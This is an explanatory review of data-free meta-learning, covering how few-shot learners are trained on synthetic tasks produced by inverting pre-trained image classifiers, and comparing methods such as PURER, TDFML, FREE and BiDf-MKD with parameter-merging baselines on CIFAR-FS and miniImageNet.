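# Learning Few-Shot Generalisation from Synthetic Tasks Generated by Pre-Trained Models

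## What does it mean to learn few-shot learning from pre-trained models alone?

Data-free meta-learning trains a model to learn new classification tasks from a few examples each, using only a collection of models that other people have already trained. It addresses few-shot learning, the problem of recognising a class from very little labelled data, when the large datasets researchers normally use are unavailable.

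Suppose someone has downloaded 100 image classifiers, each of which sorts pictures into its own five classes, but has none of the photographs used to train them. They now need to recognise five new species of beetle from one photograph of each. None of the classifiers has an output for any of these species. A new network trained from scratch on the five photographs would fit them but learn little about what distinguishes the species, because it has far more parameters than five pictures can determine. The 100 classifiers can therefore help only through something more general they have learned, such as features that distinguish many kinds of object.

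Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture, Dataset and Model-Scale Agnostic Data-free Meta-Learning* that many people and institutions publish a trained model but withhold its training data for privacy, safety or ethical reasons. The public model hub Hugging Face held over 500,000 pre-trained models in 2024, about 14,500 of them for image classification, according to Ferreira (2025) in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*.

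### Tasks and episodes

Researchers study few-shot learning through small classification tasks. An N-way K-shot task has N classes with K labelled examples each. These N × K examples form the support set, which the learner may adapt to. The learner must then label the query set, which holds further examples of the same classes. The beetle problem is a 5-way 1-shot task. Random guessing gets 1/N of the query set right on average, which is 20% in a 5-way task.

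The usual way to train for such tasks comes from *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). Following the principle that "test and train conditions must match", the paper trains a learner on a long series of simulated few-shot tasks, called episodes. To make an episode, the experimenter draws N classes at random from a large labelled dataset, then K examples of each class for the support set and some of the remaining examples for the query set. The learner adapts to the support set and labels the query set, and training updates its parameters based on its query-set errors. The classes change between episodes, so class three may be a frog in one and a boat in the next. The learner therefore has to get better at learning from the support set, because memorising which picture goes with which number doesn't help.

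This training goes by the name of meta-learning, and the model that undergoes it is the meta-learner. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Distributionally Robust Data-Free Meta-Learning*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D^{q};\, \mathcal{A}[D^{s};\theta]\big)$$

Here θ denotes the meta-learner's parameters, T a task, and p(T) the distribution that tasks come from. D^s and D^q are the task's support and query sets. 𝒜[D^s; θ] is the classifier that results when the meta-learner adapts to the support set. The loss ℒ measures how badly that classifier does on the query set, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks. The objective therefore favours parameters that do well after adaptation, on examples not used for adaptation, regardless of how well they classify beforehand.

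Methods differ mainly in the adaptation step 𝒜. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of options, from nearest-neighbour methods, which are fast but depend entirely on the quality of a learned similarity measure, to methods that run gradient descent on each new task, which are slower but can adapt more to it. Data-free work uses learners from both ends of this range.

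### MAML, ANIL and ProtoNet

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, is the work of Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. In MAML, θ is the starting point of an ordinary neural network. For each task i, an inner loop takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support set. With a single step of size α, the adapted parameters are

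$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(D^{s}_i;\theta)$$

An outer loop then moves the starting point itself. It adds up the losses of the adapted networks on their query sets, over a batch of tasks, and takes a step of size β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(D^{q}_i;\theta'_i)$$

Since θ′ᵢ depends on θ, the outer gradient passes through the inner gradient step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that they could omit these with little loss of accuracy. On 5-way tasks from miniImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, the simplified version scored 48.07% with one shot and 63.15% with five, against 48.70% and 63.11% for full MAML. A plain fine-tuning baseline scored 28.86% with one shot.

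Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked how much of MAML's inner loop does any work. They took a network that MAML had trained and froze all its layers but the last at test time, so that only the last could adapt. On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, accuracy slipped from 46.9% to 46.3% with one shot and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They then built the restriction into training as well, and named the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". If the network has L layers with parameters θ₁ to θ_L, the inner step is

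$$\theta' = \big(\theta_1,\,\dots,\,\theta_{L-1},\;\; \theta_L - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_L}\mathcal{L}(D^{s};\theta)\big)$$

The outer loop still updates every layer. The last layer has to adapt because it ties features to class numbers, which change from task to task. ANIL scored 46.7% with one shot, close to MAML, and 61.5% with five, a little behind it. Its training steps ran 1.7 times as fast on average. Most of what a learner trained on synthetic tasks carries over to a new task lies in its features, so the synthetic tasks have to teach good features above all.

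Prototypical networks, or ProtoNet for short, take no gradient steps on a new task. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network f with parameters θ that maps each image to a vector. For every class k in a task, they average the vectors of the support examples S_k into one point, the prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in S_k} f_{\theta}(x_j)$$

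A query image x then belongs to class k with a probability that shrinks as its vector moves away from c_k:

$$p_{\theta}(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-d(f_{\theta}(x),c_k)\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\!\big(-d(f_{\theta}(x),c_{k'})\big)}$$

Their main experiments use squared Euclidean distance for d. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the vector of the single photograph. Adaptation only requires computing N averages, and θ does not change.

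ProtoNet scored 49.42% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 68.20% on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Both scores are higher than MAML's, but the comparison is loose because Snell and colleagues used 64 filters per layer where Finn and colleagues used 32, and trained on harder episodes, with 30 classes for the 1-shot learner and 20 for the 5-shot one. MAML and ANIL are usually classified as gradient-based meta-learners, and ProtoNet as a metric-based one. Data-free methods can use either kind.

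### Putting a model in the place of each task

Everything so far presupposes a labelled dataset from which to draw episodes, and the person with the 100 classifiers has none. Hu and colleagues, in the paper that introduces their method TDFML, state the data-free problem by replacing each task with a model that someone trained on it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim \mathcal{M}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D^{q};\, \mathcal{A}[D^{s};\theta]\big), \qquad (D^{s},D^{q}) = \mathrm{Syn}(M)$$

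𝓜 is the pool of pre-trained models, and M is one model from it. Syn is any procedure that uses a model to generate synthetic support and query sets, which together make a pseudo-task. Most methods use model inversion, which adjusts inputs until M assigns them chosen labels. The rest of the objective is the same as before, so 𝒜 can be MAML, ANIL or ProtoNet.

The average now runs over a pool of models, which severely limits the number of tasks. An experimenter with data can draw about 7.6 million different 5-way tasks from 64 classes, while a pool of 100 models supplies only 100. Hu and colleagues describe the tasks in this setting as sparsely sampled, and note that MAML typically trains on more than 60,000.

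The problem statement also requires the classes in the test tasks to be new to both the source models and the meta-learner, as Hu and colleagues specify in the paper on their earlier method, PURER. Otherwise one of the source models might already recognise the test classes, and a good score would be weak evidence of learning from few examples. The new classes can still be related to the ones the source models were trained on. *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2026) states the usual assumption that the source models take the same type of input as the target tasks and come from the same or a related domain.

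Researchers have both relaxed and tightened the setting. *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* relaxes it by allowing real images without labels. Several pre-trained models give these images soft labels (probability distributions over classes), and the labelled images make up the training tasks. *Learning to Learn from APIs* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tightens it by assuming that the user can query a model but cannot see its parameters. The method therefore has to estimate the gradients needed for model inversion from the model's outputs on many queries.

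### The standard test

In experiments, researchers have the data but withhold it from the meta-learner. Two datasets, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, recur throughout this literature. Vinyals and colleagues made miniImageNet from the much larger ImageNet. It has 100 classes with 600 colour photographs each, at 84 × 84 pixels. CIFAR-FS uses the 100 classes of the older CIFAR-100 dataset, also with 600 images each, but at only 32 × 32 pixels. The standard split of both datasets uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, with no class shared between them.

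CIFAR-FS is a relatively easy benchmark because its classes are split at random, so similar classes can end up in both the training and test sets. FC100, also made from CIFAR-100, reduces this overlap by keeping each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups of classes whole when splitting the data. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019) reports that ProtoNet, trained on real data, scores 55.5% on CIFAR-FS and 35.3% on FC100 in 5-way 1-shot tasks. FC100 also has slightly fewer training classes, 60 instead of 64, but *Meta-Generating Deep Attentive Metric for Few-shot Classification* (2020) likewise attributes its difficulty to the smaller overlap. Good data-free results on CIFAR-FS are therefore for new classes that may closely resemble the training classes.

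To build the model pool, Hu and colleagues draw 100 N-way tasks from the training classes and train one classifier on each by ordinary supervised learning. In the main experiments, the classifiers and the meta-learner are all Conv4s, small networks of four blocks. Each block has a convolution, batch normalisation, a simple non-linearity and a pooling step that halves the image's width and height. Once the classifiers are trained, the training images are not used again, and the meta-learner trains only on pseudo-tasks.

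To test the meta-learner, the experimenters draw 600 tasks of real photographs from the 20 test classes, let it adapt to each support set, and average its accuracy on the query sets. Results usually appear with a margin, such as 38.66 ± 0.78 for PURER on 5-way 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks. Hu and colleagues describe the margin in the PURER paper as a standard deviation, but it is too small to be the spread between single tasks. With 75 query photographs in a task, chance alone would move a task's accuracy by five or six points. Snell and colleagues report margins of much the same size as 95% confidence intervals for the mean of 600 tasks, and it is sensible to read these figures the same way. Such an interval accounts for chance in which test tasks were drawn, but not for variation between training runs or in which 100 models were in the pool.

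Accuracy can also change a good deal while the meta-learner trains, so the timing of the measurement matters. Hu and colleagues' TDFML paper reports two test accuracies. BEST is for the checkpoint (a saved copy of the meta-learner) selected using the validation classes, and LAST is for the meta-learner at the final training step. For PURER with ANIL as the learner, on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, BEST was 51.63% and LAST was 41.24%.

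BEST requires real labelled images from the 16 validation classes. Someone with 100 models and five photographs of beetles has no such images, so they cannot tell which checkpoint to keep. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that saving the best meta-learner is impractical without a validation set. LAST is therefore a more realistic estimate of the accuracy that person would get. The distinction also matters when reading older results, such as the single figure of 51.95% that the PURER paper gives for 5-way 5-shot on CIFAR-FS. That figure is close to the BEST result reported later and more than ten points above the LAST result.

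## How is a trained classifier turned into a new training task?

Most methods carry out Syn, the step that turns a trained classifier into a pseudo-task, by model inversion. The experimenter chooses labels, then uses gradient descent to adjust images until the classifier's outputs match those labels. The classifier's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights and keeps the images fixed. Inversion is possible because backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, just as it does with each weight.

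### Working backwards from a label

Take a source model with parameters ψ that sorts images into N classes. The experimenter chooses a label y for each image they want and fills the image x̂ with random noise. PURER draws every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The source model processes this noise and outputs a probability for each class. The classification loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the chosen class. A 5-way classifier that spreads its probability evenly gives a loss of ln 5, about 1.61. The loss falls to 0.05 once the chosen class has 95% of the probability. Each step of gradient descent, of size β, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss:

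$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} - \beta \nabla_{\hat{x}}\, \mathcal{L}_{inv}$$

The classification loss alone is a weak guide, because a great many images can make it small. The source model's training data contained only photographs, so nothing in training lowered its confidence on meaningless patterns. Inversion methods therefore add penalties that keep the images closer to natural ones. In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues minimise

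$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{(\hat{x},y)\in\mathcal{D}} \ell(\hat{x},y;\psi) + \mathcal{R}_{prior}(\hat{x}) + \mathcal{R}_{feature}(\hat{x})$$

where 𝓓 is the set of synthetic images with their chosen labels. The term R_prior is a weighted sum of two simple measurements. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled image costs more than a smooth one. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the pixel values. The term R_feature comes from DeepInversion, a method that Hongxu Yin and colleagues published in 2020 for passing on what a network has learned without its training data. It accounts for most of the difference that penalties make.

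### Matching the batch-normalisation statistics

R_feature uses statistics stored in the model's batch-normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers computes the mean and variance of each channel (the output of one filter) over a batch of images, then rescales the channel to have mean zero and variance one. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances to use after training, when the model may have to classify one image at a time, with no batch to average over. Anyone who downloads the model gets these averages along with the weights.

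The stored averages are measurements of the lost photographs. If a filter responds to vertical edges, its stored mean records how strongly such edges appeared in the training images on average, and its stored variance records how much this varied. DeepInversion's penalty compares these values with the same measurements on the synthetic images:

$$\mathcal{R}_{feature} = \sum_l \big\|\mu_l(\hat{X}) - \mu_l^{BN}\big\| + \sum_l \big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{X}) - \sigma_l^{2,BN}\big\|$$

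Here μ_l(X̂) and σ²_l(X̂) are the mean and variance of the channels in layer l over a batch of synthetic images X̂, and the superscript BN marks the stored values. A batch of noise produces quite different channel averages from a batch of photographs, so its penalty is high. The stored values pool all the classes, so they constrain the batch as a whole, while the classification loss determines each image's class.

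In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues tested each penalty by comparing a ProtoNet learner trained on images made with that penalty alone to one trained on images made with no penalties. The figures are accuracies (%) on real 5-way tasks.

| Penalty | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.56 | 49.62 | 27.64 | 36.42 |
| L2 norm | 32.02 | 49.12 | 27.66 | 36.23 |
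| Total variation | 33.21 | 50.06 | 27.07 | 37.08 |
| Batch-normalisation matching | 41.91 | 58.25 | 33.82 | 43.97 |

Matching the batch-normalisation statistics adds between six and nine points of accuracy. The L2 norm and total variation change accuracy by less than a point, which is within the margins of about 0.7 on each figure. They favour smooth images with moderate pixel values, whatever the source model's training data looked like. Of the three, only batch-normalisation matching uses information about that data.

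The exact weight on the matching penalty matters little. Hu and colleagues varied it from 0.0001 to 0.1, and 1-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS stayed between 40.10% and 41.91%.

The nine-point gain may be partly specific to TDFML. BiDf-MKD, the method in *Learning to Learn from APIs* (Hu et al.), has no batch-normalisation term in its loss, yet it reached 37.66% on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks when given the source models' true gradients. That is five points more than TDFML without penalties. One possible reason is that TDFML's loss also has a term that favours images on which the meta-learner does badly. Without a penalty for unnatural images, this term could push generation towards images that are hard only because they are unnatural.

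Some networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch-normalisation layers. For these, Hu and colleagues suggest using the statistics stored in a publicly available ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. The synthetic images would presumably have to pass through the ResNet-50 as well, since its statistics describe its own channels. Those statistics come from the photographs that trained the ResNet-50, so they can make the synthetic images look more like photographs in general but carry no information about the source model's training data. Hu and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of this substitution.

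### One pseudo-task from start to finish

Suppose one of the 100 downloaded models classifies pictures as apples, clocks, foxes, trains or tulips, and the experimenter wants a 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class. A task with K support and m query images per class needs K + m images per class, so this one needs 20 per class and 100 in all.

1. The experimenter writes down 100 labels, with twenty each of the numbers 0 to 4. These are the positions of the model's five outputs. Inversion works without the class names, so the experimenter need not know that output 2 means "fox".
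2. They create 100 images of random noise at the size the model expects, which is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours for CIFAR-FS.
3. The model processes all 100 images. The experimenter computes the classification loss for each image and the batch-normalisation penalty for the batch.
4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the total loss with respect to every pixel, and a small step changes the images accordingly. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often several hundred times.
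5. The experimenter keeps the batch with the lowest loss and splits it at random within each class. Five images per class go into the support set and fifteen into the query set.

The result is a pseudo-task with 25 labelled support images and 75 query images. ANIL and ProtoNet can both train on it without any change.

Methods differ in when they optimise the images. TDFML generates new pseudo-tasks once every 200 training iterations and finishes optimising the images before the meta-learner trains on them. PURER starts from a small set of noise images, takes one gradient step on them per iteration, and draws its training tasks from the current set, so its earliest tasks are little more than noise.

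### Optimising pixels or training a generator

The procedure above optimises each pixel directly, as PURER does. The alternative is to optimise the weights of a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into images. The loss is the same, but the gradient passes from the source model through the image into the generator.

TDFML's generator takes 256 random numbers and the desired label. One fully connected layer expands each input, and the outputs together form a coarse 8 × 8 grid of features. Two rounds of upsampling and convolution then turn the grid into a 32 × 32 colour image.

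Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches within TDFML on CIFAR-FS. Optimising pixels gave 39.78% on 1-shot tasks and 56.43% on 5-shot tasks, while the generator gave 40.80% and 57.11%. The margins of error are between 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the generator's lead of 0.7 to 1.0 points could be chance.

The paper gives two reasons to prefer a generator. First, its number of parameters stays fixed as the number of images grows. This is no advantage for a single small task, because the 100 images in the example contain 307,200 pixel values, while the generator's first layer alone has over a million weights, based on the layer sizes in the paper. Second, a generator uses the same convolutions for all its images, and these favour coherent shapes and textures over unrelated pixels, even before training. A generator can also carry what it learns from one source model to the next, unlike separate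 pixels.

### Learning from the source model's full output

So far each synthetic image has only the label the experimenter chose for it. The source model can provide a richer target, its predicted probability for each class. For a synthetic apple, it might assign 80% to apple, 15% to tulip and 5% to the other three classes combined. Training one model to reproduce another's probabilities, called soft labels, is known as knowledge distillation.

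TDFML uses soft labels in the outer loop. The learner adapts to the support set in the usual way, and the outer loss then measures how far its predictions on the query images X^q are from those of the source model M:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{A}[D^{s};\theta](X^{q}),\; M(X^{q})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. BiDf-MKD uses distillation in both loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the meta-learner learns to imitate the source model on the support images. The outer loop then adjusts the meta-learner's initial weights so that the copy also imitates the source model on the query images.

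Soft labels probably help for two reasons. First, the 15% on tulip shows that the two classes resemble each other, which the label "apple" alone does not. Both groups of experimenters give this reason. Second, soft labels should correct for imperfect inversion. If optimisation stops when the source model gives an image only a 55% probability of being an apple, a hard label overstates what the image shows.

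Three experiments on CIFAR-FS found similar gains. In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues added soft labels to an otherwise complete system and raised 1-shot accuracy from 38.76% to 40.80% and 5-shot accuracy from 54.91% to 57.11%. The supplement to *FREE*, a paper on faster inversion, reports increases from 37.81% to 39.13% with one shot and from 50.35% to 52.58% with five. Hu and colleagues also added BiDf-MKD's distillation to a version trained only on recombined old tasks, which raised 1-shot accuracy from 33.13% to 35.09% and 5-shot accuracy from 44.45% to 46.94%. That comparison isolates the effect of distillation less well, because the simpler version also lacked training on each source model's own task. The three papers share several authors and use the same small networks, so their results are not fully independent.

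Distillation works here only with the two-loop structure. Hu and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate the source models one after another, without an adaptation step. It scored 20.04% on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, which is chance level. Output 3 means "train" in one source model and something unrelated in the next, so what the single model learned from each did not help on a new task.

Soft labels are also unavailable when a task takes its classes from several source models, because no single model has an output for all of them. The learner must then use hard labels.

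### A generator shared by all source models

Inversion is slow because each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the source model for every image. In *FREE* (2024), Wei, Hu and colleagues measured the backward pass for one image at 0.03 GFLOPs (billLion arithmetic operations) for a Conv4 at 32 × 32 pixels and 128.34 GFLOPs for a ResNet-50 at 224 × 224, over 4,000 times as much. The total computation is this figure multiplied by the number of images and the number of steps, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use fewer steps.

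Earlier generator methods trained a fresh generator for every source model, typically for hundreds of steps. Wei and colleagues reasoned that basic features and textures are common to all the source models, so a generator should not have to relearn them each time. They apply the idea behind MAML to the generator itself, with each source model playing the part of a task. The training has two levels:

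- **Inner loop.** For source model i, the method copies the shared generator, with parameters θ_G, and draws random inputs Z. It then takes five gradient steps on both to lower the inversion loss for that model, which gives adapted parameters θ_G^i. The images from this adapted copy make up the pseudo-task.
- **Outer loop.** The method computes the gradient of the loss at the adapted parameters for a batch of b = 4 source models, and applies the average to the shared generator:

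$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G - \gamma\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_{\theta_G^i}\, \mathcal{L}_G^{k}(\hat{X}_i)$$

Here γ is the step size, k is the number of inner steps and X̂ᵢ is the batch of images for source model i. Over many rounds, the shared generator moves to a starting point from which five steps are enough for any model in the pool. The outer gradient omits the second derivatives, as in the simplified version of MAML.

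Wei and colleagues timed only the inversion, on a single GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. The accuracies are for 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks. BiDf-MKD has access to the source models' true gradients in this comparison.

| Method | Inversion time, CIFAR-FS | Inversion time, miniImageNet | 1-shot accuracy (%) | 5-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURER | 1.21 h | 1.31 h | 38.66 | 51.95 |
| BiDf-MKD | 2.47 h | 8.87 h | 37.66 | 51.16 |
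| FREE, two steps | 0.05 h | 0.25 h | 36.56 | 47.31 |
| FREE, five steps | 0.11 h | 0.41 h | 39.13 | 52.58 |

The paper's headline 20-fold speed-up is relative to BiDf-MKD. FREE is 11 times as fast as PURER, the faster of the two older methods, on CIFAR-FS and about three times as fast on miniImageNet. These times exclude training the meta-learner. Hu and colleagues report that PURER takes 2.65 hours on the same model of graphics card, including both inversion and meta-learning. If the two papers' figures are comparable, replacing PURER's inversion with FREE's would shorten that run by about 40%.

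FREE's accuracy gain over PURER is less than a point, and part of it comes from a separate technique that reduces conflicts between tasks from different source models. To isolate the effect of the shared generator, Wei and colleagues compared it with a generator that is passed from one source model to the next, also with five steps for each model. The shared generator raised 1-shot accuracy from 36.33% to 37.43% and 5-shot accuracy from 47.67% to 49.54%. Cutting the steps from five to two lowered 5-shot accuracy by more than five points, so five is not far from the minimum for this design.

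The paper is unclear about whether FREE uses a batch-normalisation penalty. Wei and colleagues say they use the DeepInversion loss, which includes one, but their formula has only a classification term and a term that favours images on which the source model and the meta-learner disagree. If the formula is complete, FREE is a second method, after BiDf-MKD, that gets fairly good results without the penalty that matters so much in TDFML.

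### When the source model is behind an API

Everything above except soft labels requires the source model's weights. Many commercial models are available only through an API, a service that accepts an image and returns the model's output. Hu and colleagues designed BiDf-MKD for this black-box case.

By the chain rule, the gradient that the generator needs is a product of two factors. One is how the image changes with the generator's weights, which the user can compute because the generator is their own. The other is how the loss changes with the image. This would normally require backpropagation through the source model, so BiDf-MKD estimates it from the outputs instead. It adds a tiny random change to the image, queries the API again, and checks whether the loss went up or down. With q random directions u₁ to u_q, the estimate is

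$$\hat{\nabla}_{\hat{x}}\,\ell = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\Big(\ell(\hat{x}+\mu u_i,\,y) - \ell(\hat{x},\,y)\Big)\,u_i$$

where d is the number of pixel values in the image and μ is the small size of the change. A direction that raises the loss sharply gets a large positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. Their average points roughly uphill, so the generator moves the opposite way. The API must return probabilities for this to work. If it returned only the name of the top class, a tiny change to the image would almost never alter the answer.

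Hu and colleagues use 100 directions as a compromise between accuracy and time. Each image needs 101 queries per step, so one step on a batch of 100 images takes 10,100 queries, and 200 steps would take about two million for a single source model. The gradient estimate is also rough, because 100 directions cover only a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-FS image.

The loss of accuracy is nevertheless modest. On CIFAR-FS, estimated gradients gave 35.48% with one shot and 47.58% with five, against 37.66% and 51.16% with true gradients. On miniImageNet the scores were 29.35% and 39.47%, against 30.66% and 42.30%. The TDFML paper reports that Hu and colleagues later combined the same estimator with TDFML and reached 38.23% and 51.36% on CIFAR-FS. These accuracies are BEST figures. The LAST figures were only 26.42% with one shot and 27.31% with five for black-box BiDf-MKD, against 37.83%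 and 50.42% for black-box TDFML. Hu and colleagues also report that BiDf-MKD took 5.71 hours to run, roughly double the time of PURER or TDFML with access to the weights.

BiDf-MKD also changes how the query set is made, to address a problem that Hu and colleagues call knowledge vanish. Images from the same inversion tend to look alike. If the query images closely resemble the support images, a learner that has adapted to the support set already makes nearly the same predictions as the source model on the query set, which leaves the outer loop almost no error to learn from. BiDf-MKD therefore generates the query set after the learner has adapted, using a loss that favours images that both models assign to the same class but with different probabilities. These images tend to lie near the boundary between classes. Adding this step to distillation raised accuracy by 0.39 points with one shot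 and 0.64 with five, both within the margins of error.

### What inversion cannot recover

The stored statistics and the weights hold far less information than the original photographs. A Conv4 with 32 filters in each of its four blocks stores one mean and one variance per filter, 256 numbers in total, while the 3,000 CIFAR-FS photographs of five classes contain over nine million pixel values. Many different sets of images would match the 256 numbers and be classified equally well, and inversion finds one of them.

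A classifier's weights mostly preserve the information it needed to tell its own classes apart. A classifier that separates apples from trains can do so largely by colour and outline, so its weights need not encode what an apple looks like from below or on a crowded market stall. Hu and colleagues note that PURER's images cannot cover all the meaning in real ones, and they try to compensate at test time. After the learner adapts to the real support set, PURER inverts the adapted learner to produce synthetic images of the new classes, then adjusts the features so that real and synthetic images of the same class lie close together. This should make the learner rely on what the two have in common. On miniImageNet, this step raised the accuracy of a basic version of PURER from 28.02% to 29.86% with one shot and from 33.77% to 36.66% with five.

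The small classifiers used in the experiments produce cruder images than readers of these papers might expect. Wei and colleagues describe theirs as full of high-frequency patterns and textures. The recognisable apples and flowers that illustrate the TDFML paper come from CLIP, a much larger model trained on images with captions, which Hu and colleagues chose because large models' features look more natural to people.

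Good training tasks do not seem to need recognisable images. BiDf-MKD's black-box images look nothing like the original photographs, but 1-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS is only about two points lower with them than with white-box images that do resemble the originals. Hu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18, which is deeper than a Conv4, yields visibly better images. When they replaced PURER's all-Conv4 pool with a mixture of Conv4s and deeper networks, 1-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS rose from 38.66% to 39.15%, but 5-shot accuracy fell from 51.95% to 49.08%.

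Many owners withhold their data to protect the people in it, and the missing detail may help with this. Hu and colleagues argue that black-box inversion avoids privacy leaks because its images look so unlike the originals, though they accept that inversion with access to the weights can expose sensitive information. Their evidence is a visual comparison of sample images, which cannot establish that the method is private, because a statistical test could still find information about the training data in an image that looks like noise to a person.

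## Does this beat simpler uses of the same models, and how far short of real data does it fall?

Models with the same architecture have the same number of parameters, so they can be averaged. The most direct way to use a pool of them is to average each parameter across the models and fine-tune the resulting network on the support set of each new task. This needs no synthetic images and almost no computation, so inversion is worth the extra work only if it does better.

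### Merging the parameters

In the TDFML paper, Hu and colleagues averaged 100 Conv4 classifiers in this way. On real 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, the averaged network scored 23.96% with one shot and 27.04% with five. A Conv4 with random starting weights, trained on the same support sets, scored 28.59% and 34.77%, so averaging did worse than ignoring the source models. Averaging more models also lowered the scores. An average of ten models scored 27.99% and 36.92%, and an average of 50 scored 24.05% and 28.16%.

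Averaging fails because the same position in two lists rarely has the same role. The filters in a layer have no natural order, so swapping filters 3 and 7 of a trained network, along with the connections leading out of them, changes its list of numbers but not what it computes. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different orders. Filter 3 may respond to vertical edges in one model and to patches of green in another, and the average of the two responds well to neither.

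Averaging many models also tends to cancel out their weights. The average of 100 unrelated numbers centred on zero has about a tenth of their spread, so the averaged filters are faint as well as muddled, which would explain why 100 models do worse than ten. The source models also learned different tasks, so a filter that one model uses to tell trains from foxes may have no counterpart in a model that sorts flowers.

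Optimal-transport fusion, which Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi published in 2020, tries to fix the order before averaging. For each layer of two networks A and B, it looks for the cheapest way to match up their filters:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big\|w^{A}_i - w^{B}_j\big\|^2$$

Here w_i^A and w_j^B are the weights of filter i in A and filter j in B, and T_ij is the share of filter i that goes to filter j. Each filter has a fixed total share to distribute, so the method cannot send everything to one partner. It then averages the matched filters.

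Fusing networks works well when they have learned the same task. In one experiment from *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022), two networks learned to recognise digits, but only one saw any examples of a particular digit, such as 4. That network had 10% of the training data for the other digits, and its partner had the remaining 90%. Some of the fused networks were more accurate than either original. Both networks had the same ten classes, so their filters could probably be matched well.

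Matching helps much less when the source models were trained on different classes. In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues found that optimal-transport fusion scored one to two points higher than plain averaging on both CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet. They add that neither method has a meta-learning objective, so neither is optimised to produce a starting point that adapts well to new classes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-learning without data via Wasserstein distributionally-robust model fusion*, replace the average with a learned combination. They train a hyper-network, which outputs the weights of another network, to compress the whole pool into a single model. Each source model has its own input vector, called a task embedding, and training pushes these vectors apart to cover a wider range of possible tasks. For a new task, the hyper-network supplies the starting weights, and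 the learner then fine-tunes them on the support set.

Wang and colleagues called the problem Data-Free Learning To Learn and described their approach as a distributionally robust optimisation framework, so the method appears as DFL2L in the TDFML paper and as DRO in the PURER and FREE papers. Hu and colleagues treat it as the first work on data-free meta-learning, though a master's thesis that Gruber wrote during the coronavirus pandemic posed nearly the same problem under the name "data-free few-shot learning".

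The hyper-network has to output every weight of the new learner, so it suits only small models. It also requires all the source models to share one architecture. In the TDFML paper, it beats training from scratch only slightly, by 1 to 2.5 points on each of four datasets.

### Training on generated tasks

PURER was the first method to replace merged parameters with pseudo-tasks. Its 2023 results on 5-way tasks were well ahead of every merging method in accuracy.

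| Method | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 21.65 | 21.59 | 22.45 | 23.48 |
| Plain averaging | 28.12 | 32.15 | 22.87 | 26.13 |
| Optimal-transport fusion | 29.10 | 34.33 | 24.22 | 27.22 |
| Hyper-network (DRO) | 23.92 | 24.34 | 23.96 | 25.81 |
| PURER | 38.66 | 51.95 | 31.14 | 40.86 |

On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, PURER beat the best merging method by 17.62 points. On 10-way tasks, where chance is 10%, it scored 22.88% with one shot and 36.19% with five, compared with 13.40% and 15.17% for optimal-transport fusion.

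The pool behind these figures was probably much smaller than the 100 models used in later papers. The appendix to the PURER paper reports exactly 38.66% and 51.95% for a pool of 13 source models. Thirteen 5-way models have 65 outputs, just enough to cover the 64 training classes once. A small pool would explain why plain averaging looks better here than in the TDFML paper, since averaging gets worse as models are added. It would also fit Hu and colleagues' explanation that the hyper-network did poorly because it needs many source models to learn from.

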